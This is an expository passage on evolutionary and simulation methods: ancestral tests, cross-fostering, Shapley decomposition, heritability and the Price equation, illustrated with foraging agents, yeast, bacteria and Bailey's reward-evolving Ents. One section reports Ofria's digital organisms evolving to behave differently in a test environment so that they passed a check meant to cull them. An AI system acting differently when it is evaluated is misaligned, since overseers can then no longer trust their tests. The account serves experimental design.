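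Tooby and Cosmides conclude that present reproductive success cannot explain why an organism has its traits, since past selection built them. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, makes the same distinction between an adaptation, which selection built because it helped ancestors reproduce, and adaptiveness, which is whether a behaviour helps reproduction now. For example, even if fever fights infection, the animals with the highest fevers may have the fewest offspring because they had the worst infections. The correlation between fever and offspring would then make a useful defence look harmful. An experimenter can avoid this mistake by giving the same infection to agents with and without the fever response, in the world where the response evolved.

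Symons also discusses the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, among whom about half the men smoked recently introduced tobacco or cannabis. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours for a supply that lasted twelve hours, and walked back. Researchers who expect behaviour to maximise fitness tend to look for a hidden benefit in cases like this. Symons sees no reason to expect one, and thinks we can learn more about human appetites from such cases than from ordinary conditions.

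On this view, there is no general desire for fitness that could have gone wrong. Symons compares a brain with the single rule "maximise offspring" to a chess program with the single rule "win". Neither rule specifies what to do next. This argument seems strongest for foragers with simple learned policies. An agent that can plan and predict the consequences of its actions could in principle pursue offspring directly, and good results in the ancestral environment would not show whether it did.

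Some biologists objected to explaining present behaviour by past advantages. Austin Hughes thought it methodologically weak, and Paul Turke complained that nobody can observe the past directly. Tooby and Cosmides answered that this doesn't justify substituting the present for the past, and that existing traits contain a lot of information about the conditions that shaped them. Turke's complaint has some force for humans, but in a simulation the experimenter can examine a saved record of the past.

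### What to restore

The file still has to contain the conditions to which the trait is adapted. According to Tooby and Cosmides, the environment to which a trait is adapted is a "statistical composite" of the conditions that mattered to the trait while it evolved, weighted by how common they were and how much they affected fitness, rather than a place or a period. It differs from trait to trait, so the conditions that shaped the human eye are not quite those that shaped language.

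A test that uses a single saved moment can therefore mislead. Suppose one generation in five on the old plain had a drought, in which the new genomes left 0.7 children and the old ones 0.9. In the other generations they left 2.2 and 2.0. A test that used only a drought generation would favour the old genomes, even though the new ones left more children on average across all generations (1.90 against 1.78). The experimenter should save the world at many points while the trait was evolving, and report the spread of results as well as the average.

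Population density matters as much as food. If the experimenter restores the old fruit but keeps today's population density, each forager may raise about one child whatever its genome, and the new genomes will seem to fail even in their ancestral environment.

It is harder to decide whether the cultural pool counts as part of the environment, because the foragers made it themselves. The leaf grew on the old plain too. With the plain restored, the new genomes have 1.0 children if the drink stays in the pool and 2.2 if it is removed. For a single newborn, the recipes are as much a part of its surroundings as the rain, but at the level of the whole population they are a product of foragers with these genomes. The experimenter should report both results and state which recipes each one includes.

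The result also depends on whether agents in the loaded world can invent new recipes. If they can't, the test measures how the genomes perform with the recipes their ancestors had. If they can, the drink may reappear. If foragers with new genomes rediscovered it within five generations and those with old genomes took fifty, the new foragers' stronger liking for sweetness would be partly responsible for the changed conditions, and the figure of 2.2 would be correct only for the first few generations.

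### Descendants against their stored ancestors

The ancestral environment also includes rivals. Microbiologists have the most experience restoring them, because bacteria and yeast can survive freezing. They mix thawed ancestors with evolved descendants, let both grow, and count the cells of each type. *Experimental evolution with E. coli in diverse resource environments* uses one of the scores that Fink and Manhart compared, the descendants' logarithmic growth divided by the ancestors'. *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* reports that this score rose from 1 to about 1.8 in the long-running experiment with *E. coli*. The score works only if both types grow. As Kokko points out, the calculation divides by zero if the ancestor merely maintains its numbers, so subtracting the ancestors' logarithmic growth from the descendants' is safer for a simulation.

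Even a large advantage over ancestors can disappear once the ancestors die out. The evolved *E. coli* usually outnumber their ancestors at the end of a competition, but yield fewer cells than the ancestors when the two grow in separate flasks. Kokko gives an example in which a million individuals of each type share a habitat that holds only two million. The evolved type grows to 1,259,260 while the ancestor falls to 740,740, a 70 per cent advantage. Once the ancestor has died out, each evolved individual only replaces itself, and an observer who arrived then would see no advantage. An experimenter should therefore release a few new-genome foragers among many old ones and, in a separate test, fill the old plain with new-genome foragers.

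A descendant can also lose to its ancestor even though each step of its evolution was an improvement. In *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020) compared three yeast cell lines, taken from the start of an experiment, generation 335 and generation 1,000. The middle line was 3.8 per cent fitter than the first, and the last was 1.2 per cent fitter than the middle one. The last should therefore have been about 5 per cent fitter than the first, but it often lost to it, particularly when it started out rare.

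The ancestor carried a virus that produces a toxin and protects its host from it. The lineage had stopped making the toxin by generation 335 and had lost the protection too by generation 1,000. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the ancestor and repeated the competition, the last line won by 4.3 per cent at every starting frequency. Its earlier losses were therefore due to its lack of protection from the toxin, not to becoming worse at growing on sugar. That protection had stopped being useful once its rivals no longer made the toxin. The equivalent for the foragers would be old rivals that steal fruit, released among descendants that no longer guard it.

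Tests against an ancestor can also miss a real advantage. *Cryptic Fitness Advantage* describes yeast populations in which cells with two sets of chromosomes replaced cells with one, although standard fitness tests had shown no advantage. According to the paper, competition with the ancestor may not show how a type performs against the genotypes that surrounded it. But testing only against contemporaries can hide evolution. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that if bacteria and the viruses that infect them keep adapting to each other, infection rates may hardly change, however fast both evolve.

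The solution is to test each side against rivals from several times. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes an experiment in which bacteria were most resistant to ancestral viruses and least resistant to viruses from 15 bacterial generations in their future. *Community Complexity Does Not Weaken Pairwise Coevolution in a Soil Bacterial Community* used samples of two species from the start, week 6 and week 10 of an experiment, which gives nine pairings. In a steady arms race, each species should do better against past rivals than against future ones. If selection goes back and forth instead, rivals from the same time may be unusually easy or hard opponents. A simulator can extend the four-mean table in the same way, with a row and a column for each saved generation.

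### Environments that agents build for themselves

In *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, the biologists Laland and Brown (2006) doubt that modern humans are badly matched to their surroundings. They give three reasons. People build environments to suit themselves, for example by heating their houses to temperatures their bodies can cope with. Culture often solves the problems that a new environment causes, as sewers and water treatment did for diseases that spread in crowded towns. And when culture fails, genes can change quickly.

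How quickly selection can shift a trait is uncertain. Laland and Brown cite a median selection gradient of 0.16 and calculate that it would shift a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans. If the typical gradient is nearer 0.05, as Svensson's review suggests it may be, the same shift would take about 80 generations, or 1,600 years. Both rates are fast for human evolution but far too slow to keep up with a recipe that spreads in days.

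One of their examples shows how an ancestral test can be misread. Some yam farmers in West Africa cleared forest for their crops, which left standing water where mosquitoes bred, and malaria increased. A gene variant that protects people with one copy against malaria then became more common. Two copies cause sickle-cell disease, so without malaria these farmers' descendants would probably do slightly worse than their ancestors. Evolved agents can therefore score low in their ancestors' environment because they have adapted to a different one.

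A population can grow even when its members leave far fewer children than they could, because helpful changes can hide a harmful one. Laland and Brown's evidence that human behaviour is still mostly adaptive, the population growth that took off after people left the conditions of the Pleistocene, is therefore compatible with a large shortfall. Suppose the foragers had learned to cook roots as well as to make the drink, and now leave 2.5 children each, compared with their ancestors' 2.0. If they would leave 3.5 with cooking and no drink, the drink still reduces the number by one. Restoring the old recipes all at once would miss this, so the experimenter should also remove the new recipes one at a time.

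People may build what suits them, but this doesn't always help them reproduce. Agents build what their inner reward favours, such as the leaf drink whose taste the foragers like, and this helps them reproduce only as long as that reward goes with reproduction. Laland and Brown accept that this fails for sugar, salt and fat, and that harmful customs can spread, but they expect such cases to be exceptions. Their point about cultural solutions means that the experimenter should save the later world more than once. A world saved a week after the drink appears may look much worse than one saved ten generations later, when someone may have invented an equally sweet dish made from fruit.

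### Estimating how many children men would have had

Researchers have no saved copy of the environment humans evolved in, so some have tried to calculate how many children modern behaviour would have produced there. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, did this for French-speaking men in Quebec. Their social status did not predict how many children they had, but it explained up to 62 per cent of the variance in their potential fertility, which Pérusse estimated from how often they had sex. Pérusse concluded that status would still lead to more children without contraception and monogamy. If so, this answers Vining's problem of why success no longer goes with larger families.

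Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, gives the formula behind the estimate:

potential conceptions = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^Pᵢ], summed over a man's partners,

where p is the chance of conception each time a couple has sex and Pᵢ is the number of times he has sex with partner i. With one partner and 50 acts, Kanazawa's figures give 0.78 conceptions, which implies that p is about 3 per cent. Four times as many acts with the same partner raise this only to 0.998, because she cannot conceive again while pregnant. Four partners with 50 acts each raise it to 3.13.

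The 62 per cent is the top of a wide range. Status and potential conceptions correlated at 0.16 across the whole sample (less than 3 per cent of the variance) and at 0.63 among unmarried men in their thirties (about 40 per cent). Kanazawa describes the sample, which Pérusse called representative, as 433 men recruited through acquaintances of students at two universities, with some subgroups of only 8 or 14.

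Kanazawa repeated the analysis with a national survey of Americans. Men with higher incomes reported more partners since the age of 18 and more frequent sex in the past year, after controlling for age, race, marital status and religion. They did not have more children. The associations were weak. Among unmarried men, an income one standard deviation higher was associated with only 0.09 standard deviations more partners over five years, and 0.05 over one year. Kanazawa did not calculate potential conceptions for these men, but inferred that richer men would have more because they reported more partners and more frequent sex.

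These estimates leave out contraception's effect on conception but rely on the sexual behavior of people who had access to it. Without it, many would probably have had less casual sex or chosen different partners. The formula also gives every couple the same chance of conception and ignores whether a woman is already pregnant by someone else, so it can credit several men with a child that only one could have fathered. It counts conceptions rather than children who grow up. A simulation can avoid these problems by removing contraception from the environment, letting agents learn what to do without it, and counting their surviving offspring.

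Kanazawa thinks that men pursue sex as if it still led to children because their brains evolved without contraception and have difficulty taking it into account. Symons holds that people in industrial societies knowingly choose to have fewer children than they could. Surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, because men who understand contraception and want sex without children would give the same answers as the men Kanazawa describes. Potential fertility cannot distinguish between them either, because both kinds of men would have large families in the imagined world without contraception.

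### Agents that behave differently in a test

All these comparisons assume that agents behave in a loaded world as they would have in the original. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes assembled by Joel Lehman and colleagues, includes a case where a similar assumption failed. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to behave differently in the test environment. Making the test more like the ordinary world reduced the problem, and Ofria eventually solved it by tracking replication in the ordinary world.

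In Ofria's system, the test determined which organisms survived, so selection favoured any that passed it. The ancestral test creates no such pressure as long as the experimenter never uses its results to decide which genomes to keep. Agents that learn can still respond to accidental differences, such as an empty recipe pool or neighbours that are all the same age. To check for this, the experimenter can save the current world, reload it and release current newborns into it. These newborns should leave as many children, on average, as newborns in a world that ran without interruption.

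## Separating inherited from copied behaviour by exchanging genomes and cultures

Foragers on the plain now leave one surviving child each, down from two among their ancestors, and both their genomes and their recipes have changed. The ancestral test's four sets of runs paired old and new genomes with old and new recipes. They also form an *exchange experiment*, which can help show how much of the loss came from each change.

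### Newborns raised in another culture

Biologists run a similar experiment when they *cross-foster* animals, moving the young from one family to another. Danchin, Pujol and Wagner (2013) give several examples in *The Double Pedigree*. Slagsvold and Wiebe swapped eggs between the nests of blue tits and great tits, which forage in different ways, and found that young birds get their foraging habits mainly from the parents that raise them. Biologists had usually assumed these habits were genetic. Researchers who studied two closely related cichlid fishes concluded that females inherit their mating preferences, but when other researchers moved young fish between the two species, the preferences reversed.

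Danchin and colleagues recommend moving only some of each brood, as early in life as possible, so that siblings grow up in different cultures. They would also foster some young within their own culture, to test whether the move itself has an effect. In a simulation, the experimenter can raise copies of the same genome in both cultures, which gives a better comparison than siblings. The equivalent of fostering within a culture is to reload the current world and release current newborns into it.

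The experimenter should record behaviour as well as offspring. Suppose every newborn with a new genome takes up the leaf drink when it is in the pool, but a fifth of those with old genomes never try it. Drinkers leave 1.0 child each and the others leave 2.0, so carriers of old genomes average 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 1.2 children, compared with 1.0 for carriers of new genomes. From offspring counts alone, the experimenter could not tell that the old genomes do better because fewer of their carriers drink.

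A further group cannot copy at all and has to learn everything by tasting. With invented figures for that group, the average numbers of surviving children are:

| | Old recipes | New recipes | No copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old genomes | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| New genomes | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The last column shows whether a culture is worse than having none or only worse than the old one. Compared with foraging without a culture, the old recipes add 0.3 children, and the new ones subtract 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the genome.

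This group needs careful interpretation because foragers whose ancestors always copied may do badly alone for reasons unrelated to the recipes. For example, they might spend their first days standing near others, waiting for something to copy. This is why Danchin and colleagues prefer fostering to social deprivation. An animal raised in a foreign culture should still develop a normal ability to learn from others.

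### Dividing the fall from 2.0 to 1.0

The contributions of genomes and culture depend on which of them the experimenter changes first. Starting from old genomes and old recipes, the two possible orders give:

| Order | Genomes | Culture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes first | 2.2 − 2.0 = +0.2 | 1.0 − 2.2 = −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Culture first | 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Average | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

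Each of the first four figures is the effect of one specific change. Today's foragers would have 1.2 more children each if the old recipes replaced the new ones, so the drink's effect on them is −1.2. Its effect on their ancestors would have been only −0.8. The new genomes would have raised the number of children per forager by 0.2 if the recipes had stayed the same, but they lower it by 0.2 now that the drink exists.

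The *interaction* is the amount by which the effect of one change depends on the other:

(1.0 − 1.2) − (2.2 − 2.0) = −0.4.

Made separately, the two changes would add 0.2 and subtract 0.8, for a total of −0.6, but together they subtract 1.0. The extra loss of 0.4 arises because the stronger liking for sweetness, which helps foragers find fruit, also makes all of them take up the drink. This interaction depends on both changes, so no further measurement could assign it to the genomes or the recipes alone. It is also harder to measure than a simple difference because it is calculated from four means rather than two. If enough unmatched runs reduce the standard error of a difference between two means to 0.05, that of the interaction is still about 0.07.

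The averages in the last row are *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the members of a group. Each value is a factor's contribution averaged over every order in which the changes could happen. With two factors, each gets half of the interaction. The values always add up to the total and don't depend on an arbitrary choice of order, which makes them convenient for comparing many runs.

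The genomes' Shapley value is 0 because the genetic change had two effects of equal size and opposite sign, which average to zero. The culture's value of −1.0 is also an average, so it doesn't predict the result of removing the drink, which would add 1.2 children with the new genomes and 0.8 with the old ones. Splitting the interaction equally is a convention. On the plain, there is a case for counting the genetic change first instead, because the liking for sweetness grew stronger before anyone invented the drink. If genomes and recipes had changed together, there would be no historical order to follow.

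Feldman and Ramachandran (2018), in *Missing compared to what?*, compare interacting causes to the sides of a rectangle, whose area can't be divided into a part due to width and a part due to height. We can still calculate how much area the rectangle gains if its width doubles and its height stays at a given value. Similarly, the four means are the result to report for the foragers, and any division of the total is a summary of them.

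### Shares of variance and heritability

Researchers who cannot exchange genomes usually ask a different question, which is how much of the variation in a trait goes with genetic differences. The most general answer is *broad-sense heritability*, which Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026) define in *Heritability* as

H² = Var(E[Y | G]) / Var(Y).

Y is the trait, G is the genotype, and E[Y | G] is the average trait value among individuals with genotype G. *Narrow-sense heritability*, h², includes only the part of the variation in E[Y | G] that we can predict by adding up the separate effects of individual genes.

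Suppose an experimenter raises equal numbers of foragers with each of the four combinations of genomes and recipes, and ignores chance variation in offspring number. Foragers with old genomes average (2.0 + 1.2)/2 = 1.6 children, and those with new genomes also average 1.6, so the heritability of offspring number is zero. The recipes account for 96 per cent of the variance and the interaction between genomes and recipes for 4 per cent.

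Now suppose that every forager has the new recipes and half have each of the two genomes. The only remaining difference, between 1.2 and 1.0 children, is due entirely to the genomes. Heritability is therefore 100 per cent and culture's share of the variance is zero, even though the drink is why these foragers leave about one child instead of two. When a cause affects everyone equally, as is usually the case with a popular recipe, it produces no variance, however large its effect.

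Adding chance variation with a variance of 1 to the equal mixture would also change the shares, reducing the recipes' share from 96 to about 20 per cent without altering what any recipe does. A share of variance therefore describes a particular population in particular conditions. In a series of papers, the geneticist Richard Lewontin criticised the use of heritability as evidence that genes determine human differences. Shen and Feldman (2022) review these papers in *Diversity and its causes*.

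Lei and colleagues propose a measure that deals with one of these problems. They imagine giving each individual a "non-identical twin" with a different genotype, drawn from the same population, and exactly the same environment. Their *counterfactual heritability* is

ξ = Var(Y(G) − Y(G′)) / (2 × Var(Y)),

where Y(G) is the individual's trait and Y(G′) is the twin's. In one of their examples, a gene raises a trait in some environments and lowers it in others, and the effects average out. H² and h² are then both zero, but ξ is positive. The genomes in the equal mixture follow the same pattern, and their ξ is 4 per cent.

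With real organisms, researchers can only calculate upper and lower limits for ξ, since no two individuals have exactly the same environment. In a simulation, an experimenter can reload the moment of birth, replace the genome and run the same life again. But ξ is still a share of variance, so in the population where every forager has the new recipes and half have one genome and half the other, ξ is 100 per cent, apart from the effects of chance, and it still doesn't show the drink's effect.

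### Models with two kinds of inheritance

Culture can also raise estimates of genetic heritability. In 1973 Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman modelled a trait that children acquire partly from their genes and partly by copying their parents. They found that copying makes relatives resemble each other in ways researchers could easily mistake for genetic inheritance.

Feldman and Ramachandran describe how much this could matter in studies of IQ. In 1974, a group led by Newton Morton estimated from family data that the heritability of IQ was 0.75. By 1982, using a larger dataset and a model that included cultural transmission, the group estimated 0.31 for heritability and 0.42 for cultural inheritance. The later model also allowed for people choosing partners similar to themselves, so the comparison shows how sensitive heritability estimates are to a model's assumptions, but not how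 much of the drop was due to culture alone.

Genetic and environmental shares of variance can be misleading even when a model's causes are known exactly. In a model that Feldman and Ramachandran discuss, each copy of a gene adds 0.2 to a child's chance of having a trait, and each parent with the trait adds the same amount. The environmental share is about three times the genetic share, even though the model gives the two causes equal strength. If one copy of the gene has the same effect as two, and one parent with the trait has the same effect as two, the genetic share is almost twice the environmental share, although the causes are still equally strong.

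Danchin and colleagues want to estimate both kinds of inheritance together. *Inclusive heritability* is their term for the share of a trait's variation that passes between generations by any route. They start from the "animal model", a statistical method that uses a family tree to calculate how much more alike close relatives are than distant ones. They add a second tree that records who learned from whom, and divide the variance as

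σ²_P = σ²_A + σ²_C + σ²_M + σ²_CB + σ²_ENVT + σ²_R.

The total phenotypic variance, σ²_P, is the sum of the variances due to genes (A), culture (C), the mother (M), sharing a brood (CB) and the wider environment (ENVT), plus a remainder (R). The genetic part of inclusive heritability is σ²_A/σ²_P and the cultural part is σ²_C/σ²_P.

The method works poorly when parents pass on both genes and habits, because the genetic and cultural trees are then almost identical. Suppose a forager spends 0.6 hours more a day gathering leaves for each extra hour its parent spends. Genes could account for all, half or none of that increase, and the data would look the same. Fostering gives the forager a teacher who is not its genetic parent, so the two effects can be measured separately. For example, its gathering time might rise by 0.2 hours for each extra hour its genetic parent spends and by 0.4 hours for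 each extra hour its teacher spends.

When a study doesn't use fostering, researchers tend to credit the whole resemblance between relatives to genes. Danchin and colleagues cite a study of wild western bluebirds that put the heritability of helping at another pair's nest at 0.76. The study acknowledged that young birds might have learned to help from their parents. *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013) points out that in all such models, effects the analyst leaves out end up in the remainder, so the division depends on which causes the analyst chose to track.

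A simulation can log every act of copying, which gives an exact cultural tree. But if newborns always copy their parents, this tree will match the family tree, and the experimenter will still have to assign some newborns to other teachers at random to separate the two influences. Inclusive heritability covers only what passes from parents to offspring, so it would leave out most of the drink's spread on the plain, where most copying takes place between unrelated foragers of the same generation.

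### When genes, culture and learning overlap

The exchange experiment treats genome and culture as separately swappable, which works less well when genes influence what agents copy. Foragers with old and new genomes had access to the same new recipes, but only four-fifths of those with old genomes took up the drink. "New recipes" therefore describes what was available to the foragers, and the genome partly determined what each one adopted. The experimenter can separate the effects of genome and culture by assigning recipes directly. If foragers with either genome leave 1.0 children when they have to use the drink, the difference between 1.2 and 1.0 children came entirely from their readiness to copy it.

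Inherited tendencies to copy can also push heritability outside its normal range. *The Evolution of Imitation Without Cultural Transmission* (2021) models agents that start life with a genetic value for some trait and then move part of the way towards the average of their age group. If α is the fraction of the distance they move, the trait's variance among adults is (1 − α)² times the genetic variance, so heritability calculated as genetic variance over adult variance is

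H² = 1 / (1 − α)².

If two foragers have genetic values of 1 and 3 and each moves halfway to the average, they end up at 1.5 and 2.5. The variance falls from 1 to 0.25, so the calculated heritability is 4, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. The usual calculation assumes that genes and environment vary independently, but here imitation moves each forager in the direction opposite to its genetic difference from the average.

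Culture can also determine which genes spread. If the drink stayed popular for hundreds of generations, selection would favour foragers with a weaker liking for sweetness. In an exchange, this improvement would appear to come from the genomes alone, although it would never have evolved without the drink. Something similar happened to the West African farmers, whose fields led to more malaria, which made a protective gene more common. An experimenter can detect this effect by rerunning evolution from the first saved world with the drink blocked and adding the resulting genomes to the exchange as a third row. The difference between the second and third rows estimates how culture changed the genomes, although the experimenter needs many such histories to tell that effect from chance.

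Agents also learn for themselves, which can change the value of what they inherit or copy. Wu, Li and Yu (2026) tested this in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*. Their agents live on a grid of 1,024 sites and choose between resting, harvesting and dividing. Each agent has a table of preferences among these actions, revises it by learning, and passes some of the revisions on to its offspring. After 512 revisions had passed between generations, Wu and colleagues prevented agents from passing on any more. From then on, newborns either kept their inherited preferences or started with none, and they learned at one of three rates.

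A population counted as established once it filled at least 95 per cent of the sites in five consecutive samples. The table gives the number of runs out of 20 that got there and the average time they took, in sweeps of the grid, with failed runs counted as 20,000:

| Newborns' learning rate | Preferences kept | Preferences erased |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 runs, 1,390 | 0 runs, all extinct |
| 0.2 | 20 runs, 2,480 | 6 runs, 18,280 |
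| 0.8 | 20 runs, 1,210 | 20 runs, 1,610 |

Erasing the preferences led to a loss of 15,800 sweeps when newborns learned slowly, but only 400 when they learned fast. Inheritance mattered mainly because it saved newborns from learning the same things again. Wu and colleagues caution that the test doesn't account for the whole advantage of inheriting learned preferences over random ones. For the foragers, a full design would treat learning as a third factor alongside genomes and recipes, which would require eight groups and averaging over six orders to calculate the Shapley values. However, the extinctions in the first row suggest that switching learning off entirely may be too drastic a comparison.

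### Parents that revise the reward they pass on

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, describes a simulation in which mothers revise the inner reward itself before passing it on. The agents, called Ents, live for up to 200 simulated seconds at first. They eat plants, need a partner to reproduce, and can pick up coins. An Ent's reward is

reward = θ_eat × (food eaten) + θ_birth × (offspring produced) + θ_pain × (pain) + θ_coin × (coins gained),

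plus similar terms for three other things that Ents can exchange. The θs are *reward coefficients*. They start at 0.3 for eating, 1 for offspring, −1 for pain and 0.3 for coins.

Ents inherit their coefficients from their mothers, along with an expectation of how much reward they will have collected from each source by a given age. At each birth, the program compares the mother's total from a source, A, with her expectation, E:

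- if A > E, the child's θ for that source is slightly higher than the mother's
- if A < E, it is slightly lower

The expectation moves in the same direction. Only the pain coefficient never changes.

Coins are useless to Ents, and collecting them takes time and energy. When neither the rewards nor the behaviour could change, populations survived supplies of up to 30 coins every 10 seconds and always collapsed at 50 or more. Bailey then raised the supply steadily from 10 coins to either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds, and let it keep rising. "Evolution" in the table means mutation and selection of other inherited traits, such as body size:

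| What could change | Populations surviving slower rise | Populations surviving faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Evolution | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning and evolution | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning and reward coefficients | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| All three | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning with fixed coefficients only delayed the collapse, which under the faster rise came after about 7,900 seconds on average instead of 5,000. Bailey notes that Ents could have earned more reward even with these coefficients by collecting fewer coins, eating more and living longer, but they did not discover this in time, so the fixed reward was not the only problem. When mothers could revise the coefficients, the one for coins fell from 0.3 to 0.03 or 0.04 in the surviving populations, while those for eating and offspring hardly changed. The Ents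 still picked up coins nearby but no longer gave up food or mating for them.

Under the revision rule, a mother that has collected more coins than expected passes on a higher coin coefficient, even if the coins harmed her. But Ents that collect many coins have fewer offspring, so more births come from mothers that collected few, and the average coefficient falls. Bailey likens this to a majority vote.

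Further experiments support this explanation. When Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins", which provided energy and made reproduction more likely, the coefficient rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 runs, even though the supply of vitamins grew on the same schedule as the faster supply of coins. With a weak poison and the slower schedule, the coefficient fell to 0.01, and 9 of 12 populations survived. With a stronger poison and the faster schedule, all 12 populations died out before their behaviour had changed enough. Ents that had never encountered coins or vitamins, and started with a coefficient of 0.001, learned to collect vitamins and continued to ignore coins.

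Allowing other traits to evolve had mixed effects. With the faster rise in coins, every population collapsed, and Bailey suggests that harmful combinations of genes did more damage when coins were already putting the population under stress. With the slower rise, Ents evolved smaller bodies and shorter lives, and their populations became very large and eventually collected nearly all the coins without collapsing. Collecting coins had been fatal, but the changed bodies made it survivable, so the harm it did depended on the genome, as the drink's does.

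Reward coefficients do not clearly belong with either the genome or the culture, so they are best treated as a separate, Lamarckian kind of inheritance and exchanged on their own. Bailey's program stores them in the same list as the genes, and they pass only from mother to child. But they are not among the genes that mutate, and they change according to the mother's experience, as a lesson would. Other Ents cannot copy or refuse them as they can a recipe.

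All Ents in the program also share a single policy, which learns from everyone's rewards, and they cannot sense their own coefficients. An Ent born with a low coin coefficient therefore cannot behave differently because of it. The coefficient affects behaviour only through its small influence on what the whole population learns. Giving a few newborns old coefficients would reveal almost nothing, and with learning switched off, even replacing every coefficient in the population would not change behaviour. The experimenter would have to replace the genes and the policy separately, each time across the whole population, and let the shared policy go on learning.

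None of Bailey's six conditions includes random revisions of the same size. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that such a control and its design both matter. When their agents inherited random changes instead of learned ones, 18 of 20 populations became established if the changes affected the same situations as the learned ones, but only 2 or none did if the changes were spread over the whole table. A suitable control for the Ents would keep the size and number of revisions the same but choose their direction at random.

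## Separating selection from changes in transmission with the Price equation

Exchange experiments test for causes by rerunning the simulation with some parts replaced. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, can be applied to the records of a single run. It divides the change in a trait from one generation to the next into two terms. The *selection term* is the change that comes from carriers leaving unequal numbers of descendants. The *transmission term* is the change that comes from descendants differing systematically from those they inherit or copy from.

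### Two parents and four children

Let z be an agent's trait, w its number of surviving children, and Δz the difference between its children's average trait and its own. With bars for averages over the parents, and E for an average of the same kind, the equation is

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w × Δz].

The derivation takes three steps. A parent with w children contributes w × (z + Δz) to the sum of the children's traits, so the children's average is

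z̄′ = (E[w × z] + E[w × Δz]) / w̄.

Subtracting the parents' average z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives

w̄ × Δz̄ = E[w × z] − w̄ × z̄ + E[w × Δz],

and the first two terms on the right are the covariance of w and z.

Suppose the trait is the share of its time that a forager spends on its offspring:

| Parent's share of time | Children | Each child's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |

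The parents' average is 0.6, and the children's is (3 × 0.5 + 0.1)/4 = 0.4. The covariance is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4)/2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.2, and the average of w × Δz is (3 × −0.3 + 1 × −0.3)/2 = −0.6. Dividing both by the average of two children per parent gives +0.1 for selection and −0.3 for transmission, for a total change of −0.2.

So the foragers are spending less time on offspring even though selection favours spending more. Correlating time spent on offspring with number of offspring would miss this, because the more devoted parent has more children and the correlation is +1. A head count would miss it too, because the number of foragers has doubled. Marriott and Chebib's populations showed a similar split between genomes and copied plans.

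A simulation can log each agent's trait, parent and surviving children, which is all the data the equation requires. Childless agents belong in the averages with w = 0. The program has to measure the trait at the same age in both generations, or ordinary development will look like a change in transmission. If generations overlap, the experimenter can treat everyone born in some period as the parents and all their surviving children as the descendants, whenever those children were born. The experimenter can check the log by calculating the change in the average trait separately, since the two sides of the equation must agree exactly.

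The transmission term combines the effects of mutation, learning and copying. Where newborns start with an inherited level of the trait, recording it at birth and again in adulthood separates the effect of mutation from those of learning and copying. If the four children were born 0.02 below their parents and lost another 0.28 while growing up, mutation accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.30 fall.

Unequal reproduction can also work through the transmission term, because that term weights each parent by its number of children. Bailey's Ents are a good example. Suppose two mothers both have a reward coefficient of 0.3 for coins. One collects few coins and has three children with coefficients of 0.29, while the other collects many and has one child with 0.31. The average falls to 0.295. The covariance is zero, since the mothers' coefficients are the same, so the whole fall counts as transmission.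 But the revisions themselves average out to zero across the two mothers, and the coefficient falls only because the first mother has more children. The experimenter can separate these two effects by writing

E[w × Δz] = w̄ × E[Δz] + Cov(w, Δz),

where the last part shows whether parents with more children also pass on different revisions.

### Three populations of singers

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies the equation to songs. The trait is a song's entropy, meaning how hard it is to predict the next note. Low-entropy songs repeat themselves and are easier to learn. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five members of the previous generation. Fitness here is the number of learners a singer influences, and genetic descent plays no part. The three simulations differed as follows:

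| How learners choose teachers | What learners do to songs | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| They prefer simpler songs | Reproduce them without bias | Negative | About zero |
| At random | Simplify them slightly | About zero | Negative |
| They prefer complex songs | Simplify them more than selection complicates them | Positive | More strongly negative |

In all three, average entropy fell steadily, and the curves look almost identical. An observer who saw only that songs were getting simpler could not tell whether selection was causing this, having no effect or opposing it.

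Biologists can often infer selection from a steady trend because copying DNA rarely changes a trait in a consistent direction. The same inference fails for culture because people forget, improve and simplify what they learn. Nettle points to experiments in which people pass a story or an artificial language along a chain. Each person has exactly one successor, so there can be no selection, yet regular patterns such as grammatical structure emerge within a few steps. These experiments show that biased transmission is enough to produce such patterns, but not how much of real culture it explains. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas measured both selection and biased transmission for disgusting stories. People preferred to read the more disgusting stories, and also made stories more disgusting when they retold them.

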